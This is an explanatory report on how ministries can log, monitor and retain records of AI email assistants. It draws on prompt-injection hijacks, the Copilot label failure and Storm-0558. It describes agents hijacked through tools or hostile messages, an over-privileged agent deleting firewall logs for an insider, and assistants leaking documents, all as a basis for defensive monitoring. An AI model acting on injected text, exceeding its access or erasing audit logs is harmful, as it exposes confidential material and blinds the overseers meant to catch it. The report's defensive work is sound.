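An assistant usually works with its user's access, so the log of a hijacking may look like the user's ordinary work. The five governments' guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, describes an attacker who takes over a purchasing agent through one of its tools. Because the agent's identity is trusted, its logs appear legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

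When the log names Gemini as the acting application, investigators can separate the assistant's reading from the ambassador's, but they still can't tell which searches she wanted and which were prompted by a stranger's text. The State Department's method for catching Storm-0558 might also work less well here, because it looked for applications that departed from their usual behaviour, and an assistant normally reads a lot of mail.

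If the log contains the model's full input, investigators can test whether a suspicious message caused the model to make a search. They repeat the step several times with the message and several times without it, using a copy of the system that can't send anything. If the model makes the search only when the message is present, the message probably caused it. AttriGuard makes a similar comparison while an agent is working. The model's own explanation of the search isn't conclusive, because text that changed its action could also change its explanation. The test requires the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time of the investigation.

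The log also has to survive the attack. The five governments give an example of an agent that has overly broad access and deletes a firewall's logs at an insider's request. An assistant's software should be able to add log entries, but the assistant itself should have no tool that can change or delete them.

### Who should watch the assistant?

The Copilot label failure went on for weeks, partly because Microsoft took nearly two weeks to issue its first alert, apparently in response to customers' reports. The alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave administrators little reason to suspect that a confidentiality rule had failed. The Stack reports that the alert went largely unnoticed until a news site covered the fault two weeks later. The repair was still reaching customers during that time.

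Customers might have been able to shorten the first delay themselves. Copilot's records include the label on each item it reads, so a ministry that had barred it from "Confidential" mail could have set an alert for any successful read. If the records were complete during the fault, the alert would have gone off the first time Copilot read a "Confidential" email. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends feeding Copilot's records into an organisation's monitoring system to find unusual access of this kind.

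Customers noticed both this fault and the Storm-0558 intrusion before Microsoft did. A provider may also be slow to disclose its own mistakes. Microsoft published a likely explanation for the theft of its signing key, soon realised that it had no evidence for part of that explanation, and took more than six months to correct it.

The provider and the ministry should both monitor the assistant, because each has information the other lacks. Only Microsoft could identify most victims of the hacking group Storm-0558, because it could see activity across its customers. But the State Department knew what its hacked officials were working on, so it quickly understood what the hackers were after.

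The ministry needs its own copy of the logs. Google offers an interface for retrieving Gemini's logs (Google, 2025), and *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (Google, 2025) describes sending them to BigQuery, a service for analysing large amounts of data. Google also owns BigQuery, so a ministry worried about an intrusion at Google should keep a copy elsewhere.

Even an independent copy of the logs contains only what the provider recorded. If different companies run the mailbox and the assistant, the ministry can compare their logs. If Microsoft runs both, the ministry can still use labelled test messages to check that the right entries appear.

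### Secrecy, retention and public records

An audit log that saves the full text of every message the assistant reads can become a second mailbox. If an ambassador asks for a summary of forty messages on each of 250 working days, the log gains 10,000 copies a year. A spy who steals the log can read them without entering the mailbox, and may find messages that the ambassador deleted months ago.

Storing identifiers instead of text avoids most of this risk, but investigators then need the original messages to survive. A reasonable compromise would be to log identifiers, senders and tool calls for everything, and save the text only of messages from outside the ministry. This would normally capture the text of the hostile message without storing the ministry's own instructions. It would not capture the text of an attack sent from a colleague's stolen account, and would make it harder to repeat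 the model's step exactly.

The ministry also has to limit who can read the log. Google lets an organisation decide whether its investigators may view message content and whether they must justify their actions. OMB's highest level of logging gives people access only when they need it.

The right retention period depends on how long a theft might stay hidden. If the ambassador's assistant leaks her terms in March and the ministry becomes suspicious in November, Microsoft's 180-day records will be gone, but a log kept for OMB's full year will still exist. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping logs of access to signing keys until at least two years after a key expires. Even if the model company has promised to keep nothing, the ministry can keep logs this long by storing them itself while the company deletes its copy.

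Public-records law may require officials to keep some of the same material for a different reason, to document what the government did. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, advises that whether using an AI platform creates a federal record depends on what the agency does with the material, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it. A summary that an official saves and uses to justify a concession is probably a record, but one that she reads and ignores probably is not.

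Under National Archives guidance, an audit log that an agency keeps isn't necessarily a federal record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. For security purposes that is too late, because nobody knows at the time of an attack that the log will matter. The National Archives also notes that some AI products let users turn off the audit trail. Its guidance doesn't set security policy, so a ministry needs a separate rule that keeps the log running and preserves it for a fixed period.

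Australia's advice leaves similar choices to each agency. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* recommends that agencies decide which AI outputs, prompts and sources to keep based on risk. It warns that AI systems generally lack adequate records management functions, so an agency may have to move the records it needs into another system.

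### Acting on an alert in time

The State Department contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023, but the hackers were still reading the department's mail on 20 June, and Microsoft didn't cancel the stolen key until 24 June. The ReLeak tests showed that an assistant can leak a document within minutes. An analyst who read the alert the next morning couldn't get the ambassador's terms back, but warning the ambassador before the next session would still help her.

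False alarms make a quick response harder. Suppose 200 officials each make 20 requests on 250 working days, and a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The number of false alarms in a year is

$$200 \times 20 \times 250 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

or four each working day. If there is one real attack that year and the rule catches it, staff have to pick it out from 1,001 alerts. The State Department's analysts did well to take theirs seriously after earlier false alarms.

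A narrower rule would flag a dangerous sequence within one request, such as the assistant reading a message from outside, opening a labelled document, and then trying to contact an address it has never used. Software can automatically hold that last step until someone checks it, even if no analyst is on duty at the time.

A false summary involves no action that the software could hold back, so someone has to compare the summary with the original emails, preferably before the ambassador acts on it. Her private office could do this for the messages that matter most to the day's talks, using the log's list of what the assistant read. This check would also catch errors that no attacker caused.
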